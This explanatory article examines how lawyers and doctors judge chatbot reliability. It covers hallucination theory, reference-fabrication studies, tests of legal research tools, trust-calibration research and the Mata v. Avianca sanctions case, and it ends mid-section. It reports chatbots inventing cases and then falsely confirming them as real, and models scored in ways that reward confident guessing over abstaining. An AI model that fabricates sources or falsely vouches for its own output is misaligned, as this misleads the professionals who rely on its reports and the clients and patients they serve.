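# How lawyers, doctors and academics judge the reliability of chatbots, before and after public failures

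## What does it mean to have an accurate picture of a chatbot's reliability?

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a large language model with a conversational interface. The model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to produce likely continuations of whatever a user types. Lawyers use chatbots to look for cases and draft briefs, doctors to check a diagnosis, and academics to search the literature and to write. Many of the answers are right, but others are false or refer to something that does not exist, while looking just as plausible. These errors are usually called fabrications or hallucinations. In the most famous instance, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York court sanctioned a lawyer over a brief that cited invented cases. Such episodes raise the questions of how well members of these professions can tell a chatbot's good answers from its bad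 ones, and whether a public failure improves that judgement or only lowers trust.

Suppose a solicitor has an hour left to finish a submission. She asks a chatbot for authority on a narrow point about time limits, and it gives her a case name, court, year, correctly formatted citation and two sentences on what the judge decided. An invented case would look the same as a real one, so rereading the answer carefully will not help her tell which it is. She can look the case up, which takes time, or rely on what she believes about the chatbot.

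That belief is her *mental model*, the working picture of a system that a person uses to predict when it will be right or wrong. A mental model can be quite specific and still be wrong. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 members of the general public, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT. One respondent did not check its answers, trusting that the information came "from valid Google sources". A person with that picture will expect the errors that websites contain, but not a reference to a source that doesn't exist.

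### How a language model invents a reference

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, selects one of the likelier ones and adds it to the text. The probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of documents. This procedure never looks anything up, so it favors true sentences only to the extent that the training text makes them more likely than false ones.

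Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, worked out which errors to expect from language models. Models rarely make mistakes in spelling and grammar, which follow patterns that recur everywhere, or in the capitals of countries, which also recur. A birthday that appears on a single web page follows no pattern, and no amount of training can teach a model a birthday that appears nowhere. The model can still produce a date because it has learned what a birthday looks like, but 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

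Their proof runs through a simpler task. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them random errors, and sort it. Any language model can double as a sorter if one counts as valid every statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. The theorem then reads:

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the training text on the statements it rates as likely. For facts like birthdays both corrections are small, so the model generates errors at roughly twice the rate at which it missorts valid and erroneous statements, or more. As a rule of thumb, when facts follow no pattern, the fabrication rate after pretraining should be at least about equal to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a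 fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The result assumes error-free training text, so cleaner data would not solve the problem.

By the same reasoning, a chatbot should be more reliable on a landmark case that thousands of documents cite than on an obscure authority, just as it is more reliable on capital cities than on birthdays. Professionals are most likely to need help with the obscure authority. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a preprint of the same work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The chatbots gave three different titles, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007. Each title would have suited a machine learning thesis, but none was correct, and the correct year was 2001.

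Developers train the model further after pretraining, partly to reduce such errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that fabrication is not inevitable, because a model can output "I don't know". According to Kalai and colleagues, the obstacle is how developers score models. Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess can only help. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question, and more than three quarters of its answers were wrong. Its accuracy score was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

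How often chatbots produce false references depends heavily on the model. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it without web search. In 55.4% of responses, the title matched no paper in four bibliographic indexes. This rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.4% across models and was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, but it declined about half of the requests, and 21.3% of the references it did supply were fabricated. The study included some very small models and its prompts insisted on complete references, so the average does not represent ordinary use of a leading chatbot.

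When the title and an identifier in that experiment led to a genuine paper, the journal was right 97.1% of the time, but the author list was right only 51.7% of the time. The incorrect lists typically had the right first author followed by invented co-authors. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes the reverse, with real authors attached to invented titles. An academic who recognises a name in a reference therefore learns very little about whether the cited paper exists.

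### What retrieval changes

A *retrieval-based tool* fetches documents before it answers. The software turns the question into a search, pulls passages from the web or a database, and passes them to the language model with the question. The model then writes an answer that cites those passages. Some versions check whether the evidence is sufficient and search again if it isn't. The specialised legal research products work this way, and so does an ordinary chatbot with web search switched on.

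Since the model has the source's text among its inputs, it has less need to reconstruct a reference from patterns, so it fabricates fewer references, though it still fabricates some. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the web addresses cited by ten search-equipped systems. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the addresses did not work and had no record in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, so they had probably never existed. "Deep research" agents, which search many times and write long reports, had a higher rate of such addresses as a group than simpler tools, mostly because one Google agent had a rate of 13.3%. The rate for OpenAI's agent was 3.5%.

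Retrieval also introduces an error of its own. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built a retrieval-based tool for dermatology and point out, in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, that an answer may not reflect the sources it cites. The document exists, but the claim is not in it. When physicians read the sources the tool displayed, they judged that 60.6% supported its answer. A solicitor who confirms only that a case exists would miss this kind of error.

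*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) was the first study to assess legal AI products and is the standard reference on them. It found hallucinations in 17% of answers from Lexis+ AI and 33% from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, compared with 43% from GPT-4. As LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) notes, the tools dated from May 2024, so the percentages are out of date.

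A chatbot's reliability also depends on whether search is on. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares models from three Chinese families, run without internet access, and finds that the 2026 releases cite far more than the 2025 releases and give more fake references per answer. The paper conjectures that developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing, and that the models keep citing when they have no search tool. If that is right, the same chatbot behaves differently with and without search, and a user who does not know whether search is on has no good basis for predicting its errors.

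### Trust, reliance and calibration

The vocabulary for describing how well a professional's expectations fit a chatbot comes from older research on autopilots, ships' navigation and factory controls. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See distinguished trust from reliance, which are often confused in ordinary speech. *Trust* is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. *Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on the system's output.

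People's trust in a chatbot can differ from their reliance on it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank's adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust questionnaire correlated only moderately (r = 0.425) with how often they followed the AI's advice, accounting for about 18% of the variation. A survey in which doctors report little trust in chatbots is therefore weak evidence that they disregard chatbots' advice.

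Lee and See list *calibration*, the match between a person's trust and what the system can do, as one of three properties of appropriate trust. Trusting a system beyond its abilities leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, for example, failed to step in after a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when some paper-mill operators rejected their automated controllers.

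An accurate picture of a chatbot's reliability requires good *resolution* as well as a correct average. Resolution is the degree to which trust varies as capability varies, and it is poor when large differences in what the system can do produce only small differences in trust. For example, if a chatbot is right four times in five and a doctor gives every answer an 80% chance of being right, her trust is correct on average but can't help her decide which answers to check.

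*Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or time. With high functional specificity, a person judges each function separately, and might trust a chatbot to shorten a paragraph but not to supply a citation. With low functional specificity, they have one level of trust for the whole system. This matters because a chatbot's reliability can also vary by subject. Rao and colleagues found that 4.0% of the web addresses from Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to open in mathematics, and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. Trust that is specific in time changes as the system does. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports that Walters and Wilder found 55% of GPT-3.5's citations to be fabricated and 18% of GPT-4's, so an opinion formed on the older model was soon badly out of date.

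A person can be cautious about a chatbot without having an accurate picture of its reliability. One respondent in the study by Ryser and colleagues trusted ChatGPT completely when a mistake would not matter, and about 70 to 80% when the answer had to be correct. This is a sensible way to decide how much to check. But the stakes do not change how accurate the answer is, so trust based on them may not match the chatbot's capability.

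Lee and See distinguish three bases for such trust: the system's record so far (performance), the way it works (process) and the use its designers intended (purpose). A lawyer who trusts a chatbot because it has given fifty good answers in a row is reasoning from performance. A lawyer who trusts it because he believes it consults a database of cases is reasoning from process, and is mistaken if it does not.

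*Automation bias* and *algorithm aversion* are two departures from calibration. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, both when the aid gives advice and when it raises no warning. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, more readily than one would abandon a person who makes as many mistakes.

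### Measuring reliance

To find out whether people rely on the right answers, Schemmer and colleagues have each participant answer a question alone, look at the AI's advice and then answer again. The initial answer is essential. Without it, a researcher cannot tell whether someone followed good advice or would have said the same thing anyway. They set aside the cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, and calculate two shares from the rest:

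- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the person was wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases where the person was right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

Ideally, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are both 100%. Neither score means much alone, because someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first and zero on the second, while someone who always ignores it scores the opposite. Chanda and colleagues describe automation bias as high AI reliance with self-reliance close to zero.

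Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on about 200 people recruited online, who had to spot fake hotel reviews using AI advice that the researchers had set to be wrong half the time. When participants saw only the advice, they switched to a correct answer in 29.6% of the relevant cases (AI reliance) and resisted an incorrect one in 71.9% (self-reliance). When the display also highlighted the words that led to the AI's verdict, the figures were 38.9% and 69.5%. If the highlighting had only made people more likely to follow the advice, self-reliance should have dropped clearly, but it did not. The gain in AI reliance is statistically borderline (p = 0.05), and participants were still not significantly more accurate with the AI's help than alone.

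The solicitor with an hour left asked the chatbot because she did not know the answer, so she has no initial answer to record, and we can only count which of the chatbot's answers she accepts. In an invented example, a chatbot gives a lawyer 100 answers, 80 of them right. She accepts 76 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones. Then she reads about a colleague's fabricated citations, and her behaviour changes in one of two ways.

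| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 76 | 14 | 15.6% |
| Blanket distrust | 38 | 7 | 15.6% |
| Better discrimination | 76 | 4 | 5.0% |

*Blanket distrust* means trusting all answers less without getting better at telling right from wrong. The lawyer now uses half as many right answers and half as many wrong ones, so any answer she uses is as likely to be wrong as before. With better discrimination, she would still accept every right answer she accepted before and would reject ten more of the wrong ones.

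Blanket distrust leads her to reject 38 good answers, which she must replace with her own work, and to avoid seven bad ones. This is worthwhile only if accepting a bad answer does more than about five times as much harm as losing a good one. That may well be true for a citation in a court filing, but it probably isn't for a first list of arguments. A supervisor who counted only the errors she accepted, which fell from 14 to 7, could easily conclude that her judgement had improved.

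## What do lawyers believe chatbots do?

The most detailed account of what one lawyer believed a chatbot does comes from *Mata v. Avianca*. Judge P. Kevin Castel assembled it in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) from sworn statements, a hearing and the lawyer's ChatGPT prompts.

Roberto Mata sued Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. The airline asked a federal court to dismiss the claim as too late, because the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, gives passengers two years to sue. Mata's lawyers needed legal authority to show that an airline's bankruptcy pauses this two-year period. Steven Schwartz, who had practised for about 30 years, always in state courts, did the research. His firm had limited access to federal cases through a research service called Fastcase, and no account with Westlaw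 or LexisNexis, the two companies that dominate American legal research. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court.

### A "super search engine"

Schwartz had never used ChatGPT before. *The ChatGPT Lawyer Explains Himself* (Weiser and Schweber, 2023) reports that he had heard of it from his college-aged children and from articles, and believed it had greater reach than standard databases. He told the court he had "falsely assumed" it was "like a super search engine".

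His requests fit that belief. He first asked ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy suspends the time limit, and got a general discussion that cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, for specific holdings of federal courts, and for "more cases". A search engine answers such requests from an index, and the user can usually see when it finds nothing relevant. A chatbot without search has no index to exhaust, and it usually produces more cases when asked for them. In Castel's words, "the chatbot complied by making them up".

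Several things should then have made Schwartz doubt that ChatGPT was a search engine. It gave him summaries and excerpts, but never a complete judgment. He looked up the citation of the main case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it, though Judge Castel could not establish whether he did this before the first filing or only before a later one. On 15 March 2023 Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. In April Castel, who had searched for them himself, ordered that copies be filed.

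Schwartz did not take any of this as a sign that ChatGPT had invented the cases. He testified that ChatGPT had to be "finding that case somewhere", and he thought the case might be unpublished, appealed or hard to access. These guesses are reasonable for someone who believes that ChatGPT searches more widely than other tools and can therefore find cases that Fastcase lacks. Schwartz also found two of ChatGPT's cases on Fastcase, which may have reassured him. Two genuine results would be good evidence that the rest were genuine if they came from a search engine, but they are much weaker evidence when they come from a language model, because it is more reliable on well-known cases than on obscure ones.

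Schwartz had to overlook some details to keep the theory. *Varghese* had a citation to the Federal Reporter, which prints the published decisions of the federal appeals courts, so it could hardly have been unpublished. The excerpt he eventually gave the court was also incoherent. It began as a wrongful-death claim by a Susan Varghese and then became the complaint of an Anish Varghese, whom an airline had turned away from an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Schwartz said the cases had looked authentic because they had captions, judges' names and detailed facts, which are the patterns a language model imitates most easily.

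A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a person's starting belief matters. Suppose Schwartz had allowed a 1% chance that *Varghese* was fabricated, and that the service he searched misses half of all genuine federal cases. Failing to find the case there would have raised the chance to about 2%. Suppose also that opposing lawyers with full access miss one genuine published case in fifty. Their failure to find it would have raised the chance to about 50%, and a separate failure by the court to about 98%. But if he had started at zero, no amount of evidence would have changed his mind. Schwartz described a starting point very close to zero when he testified that he thought the website "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own".

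Schwartz still thought of ChatGPT as a search engine after he learned that something had gone wrong. On 4 May Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions over non-existent cases. Schwartz later said that when he read the order, he realised there must be "a major flaw with the search aspects of the ChatGPT program". He said he then asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. He said he concluded only then that it was responding to prompts "without regard for the truth", which is a fair description of a language model. About two months had passed since he filed the brief.

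### When ignorance stops explaining the conduct

Castel did not accept that the mistaken belief had lasted so long. He applied the doctrine of *conscious avoidance*, which lets a court treat a person as knowing a fact if he was aware of a high probability that it was true and deliberately avoided confirming it. Negligence, foolishness or an honest mistake is not enough, and the doctrine does not apply to someone who actually believed the fact was false.

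In Castel's view, Schwartz met the test by 25 April, when he drafted an affidavit for LoDuca to sign. By then he had failed to find *Varghese* or *Zicherman*, a decision that *Varghese* cited. He had also read Avianca's brief and understood that the court could not find the cases either. The affidavit disclosed the problem with *Zicherman* but not the one with *Varghese*. It attributed the attached excerpts to an "online database" and did not mention ChatGPT.

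Schwartz's later statements made matters worse. On 25 May he submitted screenshots in which ChatGPT said its cases were real, implying that it had misled him before he filed them. On 6 June he said he had asked ChatGPT about the cases only after the May order, when he already suspected the answer. He also swore that ChatGPT had only supplemented his research, then conceded at the hearing that it was his research. He testified that he thought "F.3d", the abbreviation for the third series of the Federal Reporter, meant "federal district, third department". Castel did not believe this, given Schwartz's 30 years as a litigator.

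Schwartz's prompts are better evidence for the "super search engine" story than his testimony, because he typed most of them before he had anything to explain, and they read like search engine queries. The finding of bad faith against him also rests on the April affidavit and what followed it, not on the 1 March brief. The belief therefore plausibly explains why he filed invented cases, but it cannot explain why he went on defending them.

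Schwartz's mistake about ChatGPT made an ordinary failure to read cases extraordinary, but it does not explain why he cited cases he had not read in full. Lawyers read what they find because even a perfect search engine can return a decision that is irrelevant or that a higher court has overruled. Schwartz knew of free websites where he could look up a decision by its citation.

LoDuca's mistake was to trust Schwartz, with whom he had worked for more than 25 years. He assumed that the research was sound and checked the brief only for style. Judge Castel found that LoDuca had also acted in bad faith, because he had made no inquiry at all. Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm and ordered them to write to each real judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

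### What other lawyers told the courts

Lawyers were still offering similar explanations two years later. For 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* (2025), reporters used a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin to pull the records of dozens of court cases in which a lawyer had formally explained or apologised. The explanations fall into roughly four kinds, only two of which concern what the lawyer thought the software did.

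Some lawyers said they did not know that chatbots invent sources. A California appeals court fined one lawyer $10,000 over a brief in which nearly all the quotations were fabricated. He had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and told the court he had been unaware that generative AI frequently makes up legal sources. A South Carolina lawyer who had used Microsoft's Copilot blamed haste and a "naïve understanding of the technology". A New York lawyer said he had no idea such tools could fabricate cases, and identified his tool as "Westlaw supported by Google Co-Pilot". Copilot is not a Google product, so he may have only vaguely understood what he was using.

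Other lawyers trusted a product because it came from a legal publisher. A Louisiana lawyer said that she had checked her citations in Westlaw Precision, which she thought was an ordinary database, and learned afterwards that it includes AI-assisted research. If that is right, she checked one AI tool's output with another, much as Schwartz asked ChatGPT to confirm its own output. A lawyer in Washington, DC, had moved to Lexis's AI product after twenty years with Westlaw and used it "as a natural language search engine". Because it had never caused a problem, this lawyer ignored Lexis's warning and did not double-check the citations. In Lee and See's terms, the lawyer's trust was based on performance and persisted despite an explicit statement about process.

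The most common explanation was that someone else did it. An Indiana lawyer with three days to file gave the drafting to a paralegal. A Florida lawyer hired a freelance paralegal for an appeal he was handling for free. An Arizona lawyer relied on a brief writer who was "experienced and credentialed". A Texas lawyer, who still dictates his documents, discovered that his law clerk had used AI. He has since banned it from his office and now requires a printout of every cited case with the relevant passage marked. We can learn little from these accounts about how lawyers view chatbots because, like LoDuca, these lawyers relied on a colleague's work and did not know, or did not ask, how the colleague had produced it.

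The remaining lawyers knew that the tools make mistakes but failed to check for them. A Michigan firm told the court that it used AI only with "strict verification and compliance checks". But its internet connection failed shortly before a midnight deadline, and it missed incorrect text in its descriptions of several cases. The firm may still have understood how reliable the software was.

All of these statements are self-serving. The lawyers made them to judges who were deciding whether to punish them, and the law gives lawyers a reason to plead ignorance. In the federal courts that Castel's order covers, a judge who considers sanctions on his own initiative must find subjective bad faith. A lawyer who knew that ChatGPT invents cases and filed them anyway is in much more trouble than one who carelessly filed them without knowing.

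That incentive has weakened a little. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) describes a recurring "black box" defence, in which lawyers plead that they did not understand the technology, and argues that ethics guidance has eroded it since 2024. For example, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 directs lawyers to understand what generative AI can and cannot do before they use it for clients. A lawyer who pleads ignorance today therefore admits a different breach, so the plea is somewhat more believable than it was in 2023. Some lawyers avoid the question of what they understood. The law firm Steptoe reports that a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, saw "no upside to denying the use of generative AI" or to calling a fabrication a typing error.

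A wider count gives some support to the claims of ignorance. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analysed 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025 in which a lawyer's filing contained errors known or suspected to come from AI. She concludes that in many of them the lawyer had not understood that the tools can be wrong. A tool was named in only 34 of the cases. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of those, Westlaw's AI tools in six and Lexis's in three, so trust in specialist products is also a small part of the problem.

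Pfefferkorn also found that 90% of the firms involved had no more than 25 lawyers, and that half were solo practices. Lawyers in small firms may use different tools, and they have fewer people to catch an error before it reaches a judge, so these figures don't show that they understand chatbots less well. Court records don't show how many lawyers at large firms believed the same things but had a junior colleague who looked up the citations.

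### Lawyers who were not in trouble

In interviews, lawyers don't speak under threat of punishment. For *Reimagining Legal Fact Verification with GenAI*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 lawyers who work outside the courtroom, on company mergers, stock market listings, compliance and contracts. The lawyers appear to work mainly in China, since they look up companies on the Chinese platforms Tianyancha and Qichacha. The interviews were about fact verification, which means confirming that what a client or a target company says about its owners, debts or lawsuits is true.

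The sample is small and mostly junior. Thirteen of the 18 participants had two years' experience or less. Eleven said they were frequent or very frequent users of generative AI, and only one had never used it. One of the researchers posted an invitation on social media, and the first volunteers recruited colleagues. The interviews took place online and lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently, then grouped the codes into themes.

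The lawyers used AI for tasks that precede or support a judgement. They asked it for an overview of an unfamiliar industry, a checklist of risks, or keywords to use in a proper search. They also used it to summarise long files, adapt templates, polish English emails and make a first pass through a contract. Ten said it saved them time and effort on routine documents. One lawyer described the change as moving from "starting from scratch" to editing a draft.

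The lawyers made the final decision themselves on whether a fact was true or a source credible. Fifteen of the 18 said this was because of their own liability, since a lawyer is responsible for whatever goes into a document they sign. They also held back confidential material. Fourteen worried about where uploaded documents might end up, and some removed names and trade secrets by hand before uploading anything. One lawyer pointed out that the client decides, so if a client forbids AI, it doesn't matter how secure it is. Lawyers may therefore avoid a chatbot for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, and we can learn little from a low rate of use about what they think of its answers.

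These lawyers understood fabrication better than Schwartz did. One of them, P6 in Han and colleagues' study, observed that false information from AI is often logically structured and seems well supported, but that when she looks for the original text, there often isn't one. Another, P13, checks the AI's interpretation of every citation against the official text, which catches misreadings of real regulations as well as invented ones.

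It is harder to say whether lawyers' trust has good resolution, meaning that it varies with the tool's actual accuracy. They trust AI to draft but not to verify, mainly because of where their liability begins. Similarly, a ChatGPT user in the survey by Ryser and colleagues trusted it less when the answer had to be correct. On this view, summarising a long disclosure is safe and saves time. But a summary may leave out the one clause that matters, and a lawyer can notice this only by reading the original, in which case the summary has saved her little time.

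The features the lawyers wanted also suggest that they have trouble telling which answers to doubt. P5 wanted a tool that would automatically exclude fictional cases. P14 wanted each statement to carry a label, such as "credibility 99%" for information from an official website, so that she would know where to look harder. For now, their rule is to check everything. This protects them from errors but removes much of the benefit of using a chatbot, and several said that tracing the sources can take longer than doing the work by hand.

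Han and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewees may describe more careful habits than they have, a common weakness of interview studies. A lawyer who says she verifies every clause is giving the answer her profession expects. The researchers did not watch anyone work or test whether the lawyers could spot a false statement.

Some lawyers use AI tools that they know to be unreliable, and can say precisely what errors to check for. In interviews for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an American public defender said that the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis produce text that sounds reasonable but often cite cases that do not support it. For example, the defender said, a tool asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence might reply that the state's courts are split and cite a case that does not say that. Another defender had asked ChatGPT for a provision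 of the Washington State code. The first answer was wrong, but with some "babysitting" the lawyer found the right one fairly quickly.

Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, surveyed a larger group in less detail. Among respondents to its 2025 survey of professional services who thought generative AI should have no part in their daily work, 40% named accuracy and reliability as their main concern, and 22% named the next most common concern, the lack of a human touch. These figures cover only people who reject the technology, and they do not show which chatbot answers those people would distrust.

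### Do specialist legal tools fabricate?

The public defender's remark contradicts the claims the makers of those tools made at launch, which Magesh and colleagues collected. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive said in early 2024 that retrieval reduces hallucinations in Westlaw's AI tool "to nearly zero", and another said the company avoids hallucinations by relying on trusted content and building in checks.

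Whether such claims are true depends on what counts as a hallucination. The LexisNexis claim holds if the word means only citing a document that does not exist, because the links in its tool lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool which answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against school segregation, would also be hallucination-free in that sense. They therefore count an answer as hallucinated if it contains a false statement or cites a source that does not support what it says. They count a correct answer without a citation as incomplete.

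The researchers put 202 questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They registered the questions in advance so that nobody could accuse them of picking ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 concerned differences between jurisdictions or recent changes in the law. Another 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as the author of an opinion. They tested Westlaw in late May 2024 and the others between 22 March and 22 April. For comparison, they used GPT-4 Turbo without search. Lawyers scored the answers by hand. Another person scored a sample of 48 without seeing the original scores and agreed with them 85% of the time.

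Westlaw's tool hallucinated about twice as often as Lexis+ AI and answered about 42% of the questions accurately, compared with 65% for Lexis+ AI. Its high hallucination rate partly reflects the length of its answers, which averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, because a longer answer can contain more errors. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than one question in six and was accurate on only 19%, largely because it gave incomplete answers to 62%. It draws on articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers and cannot search the cases and statutes themselves. When the two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI, did give a direct answer, it was not significantly more trustworthy than one from GPT-4.

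Few of the errors described in the study resemble those in *Mata*. Westlaw's tool cited a real Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court held. It also reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which a state court cannot do. Lexis+ AI presented a California rule on car searches as good law and cited as support the case that overturned it. Some errors were outright inventions, such as a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that Westlaw's tool described but that does not exist.

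Magesh and colleagues also found that the likely causes differed by product. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers. The tool had often found relevant documents and then misdescribed them. For Lexis+ AI, the most common cause, at 47%, was poor retrieval, meaning that the tool had found the wrong documents. So it would make sense to read the cited passage closely when using Westlaw and to check whether a better source exists when using Lexis+ AI, but the companies had published nothing from which lawyers could learn of this difference.

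The tools were most accurate on questions with a false premise, which is surprising because chatbots tend to go along with the user. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool often corrected the mistake, though there were only 22 such questions, too few to settle the matter. Westlaw's tool also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out any case that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, a sentence with no citation in an otherwise well-referenced answer deserves the most suspicion, yet it is the easiest to skip when checking references.

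The researchers chose hard questions to test whether retrieval had solved the problem, so the percentages don't estimate how often a practising lawyer would get a bad answer in everyday work. The products were also changing, and the answers of Lexis+ AI in particular shifted during the study.

Later evidence shows that the errors persisted after the 2024 versions, although it doesn't include a rate. The public defender's complaint about Westlaw and Lexis dates from 2025. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a case reviewed by a federal court in October 2026, in which the author of the filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The same paper cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not fall steadily. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, so a lawyer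 cannot assume that a newer model has fixed the problem Schwartz encountered.

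## What do doctors believe chatbots do?

In interviews, doctors mostly describe comparing a chatbot's answer with some view they already have of the patient. Steven Schwartz, by contrast, asked ChatGPT about a point of federal law that he did not know. The doctors' trust in an answer depends more on how well they know the subject than on a theory of how the software works.

For *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge* (2026), Kerman, Siden and colleagues interviewed 22 American generalist physicians. Fifteen had three years' experience or less, though one had 32. Before the interview, each physician used the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT to work through three mock cases. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* (Siden, Kerman and colleagues, 2025) appears to describe the same interviews, held between May and July 2024. Two of the cases asked for three possible diagnoses,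 with the evidence for and against each. The third asked what to do next, such as which drug to choose. Six of the physicians had little or no experience with chatbots.

Kerman and colleagues sum up the physicians' view as "physician as filter". The chatbot supplies a lot of information, and the physician uses her own knowledge and experience to decide what is relevant. The physicians saw the chatbot as one more information resource. They had limited trust in it, especially when it gave no references.

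The physicians' prompts also show how they thought the chatbot worked. Seven entered short queries for at least one case, as they would with a search engine, and one supposed that this was habit. Fifteen pasted in an entire case, some because they expected a more detailed answer. Six pasted only parts of a case, and one of them assumed that a whole case would "overwhelm" ChatGPT. Another physician wrote summaries to keep it from going down "rabbit holes". These last two treated the chatbot rather like a busy colleague, although it could evidently accept a whole case, since most of the others had pasted one in.

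Siden and colleagues also examined chat logs from two earlier trials, covering 95 diagnostic cases and 158 treatment cases, and found that none of these approaches was associated with higher scores. The physicians chose their own approaches, so differences in case difficulty could have hidden an effect. Still, being wrong about what to type seems to matter less than being wrong about where the answers come from, as Schwartz was.

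### What double-checking can catch

Doctors are good at catching advice that conflicts with what they know. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), physicians who rated models' diagnostic answers found several examples of such advice. One model recommended large volumes of fluid for a patient with kidney injury after heart failure, and a rater objected that the weakened heart could not cope with them. Another model proposed high doses of diuretics, which make the body shed water, for a severely malnourished patient with tuberculosis.

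A doctor's knowledge also helps her judge a diagnosis she would not have thought of. Once a rare disease appears on a list, she may recognise it, and she can compare its usual symptoms with the patient's and order a test. Kerman and colleagues therefore suggest that chatbots may help physicians by widening the range of cases they consider.

But a doctor's knowledge is little help in checking arbitrary details, such as the dose of an unfamiliar drug or the title of a paper. A doctor who understands the heart still can't work out whether a trial enrolled 400 patients or 600, so she has to look it up. Such details follow no pattern, so they are the ones a language model is most likely to invent.

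Double-checking can also lead a doctor to reject a correct answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor working alone diagnoses 70 of 100 cases correctly and a chatbot diagnoses 80. Both are right in 60 cases, only the chatbot in 20, only the doctor in 10, and neither in 10. If the doctor accepts the chatbot's diagnosis only when it matches her own, she still gets 70 right. If she recognises half of the chatbot's 20 corrections but wrongly abandons two of the 10 diagnoses that only she got right, she gets 78, which is better than working alone but worse than copying the chatbot every time. She also keeps all 10 shared errors, and when the chatbot names the same wrong disease, the check makes her more confident in it.

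One of the earlier trials fits this pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 physicians and found that access to a chatbot did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning. According to Siden and colleagues, the same chatbot scored higher by itself when researchers gave it the whole case and a structured prompt. The physicians may have filtered out good answers, but their looser prompts could also explain part of the gap. Experiments that plant wrong advice test this filtering more directly.

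### Doctors who use chatbots at work

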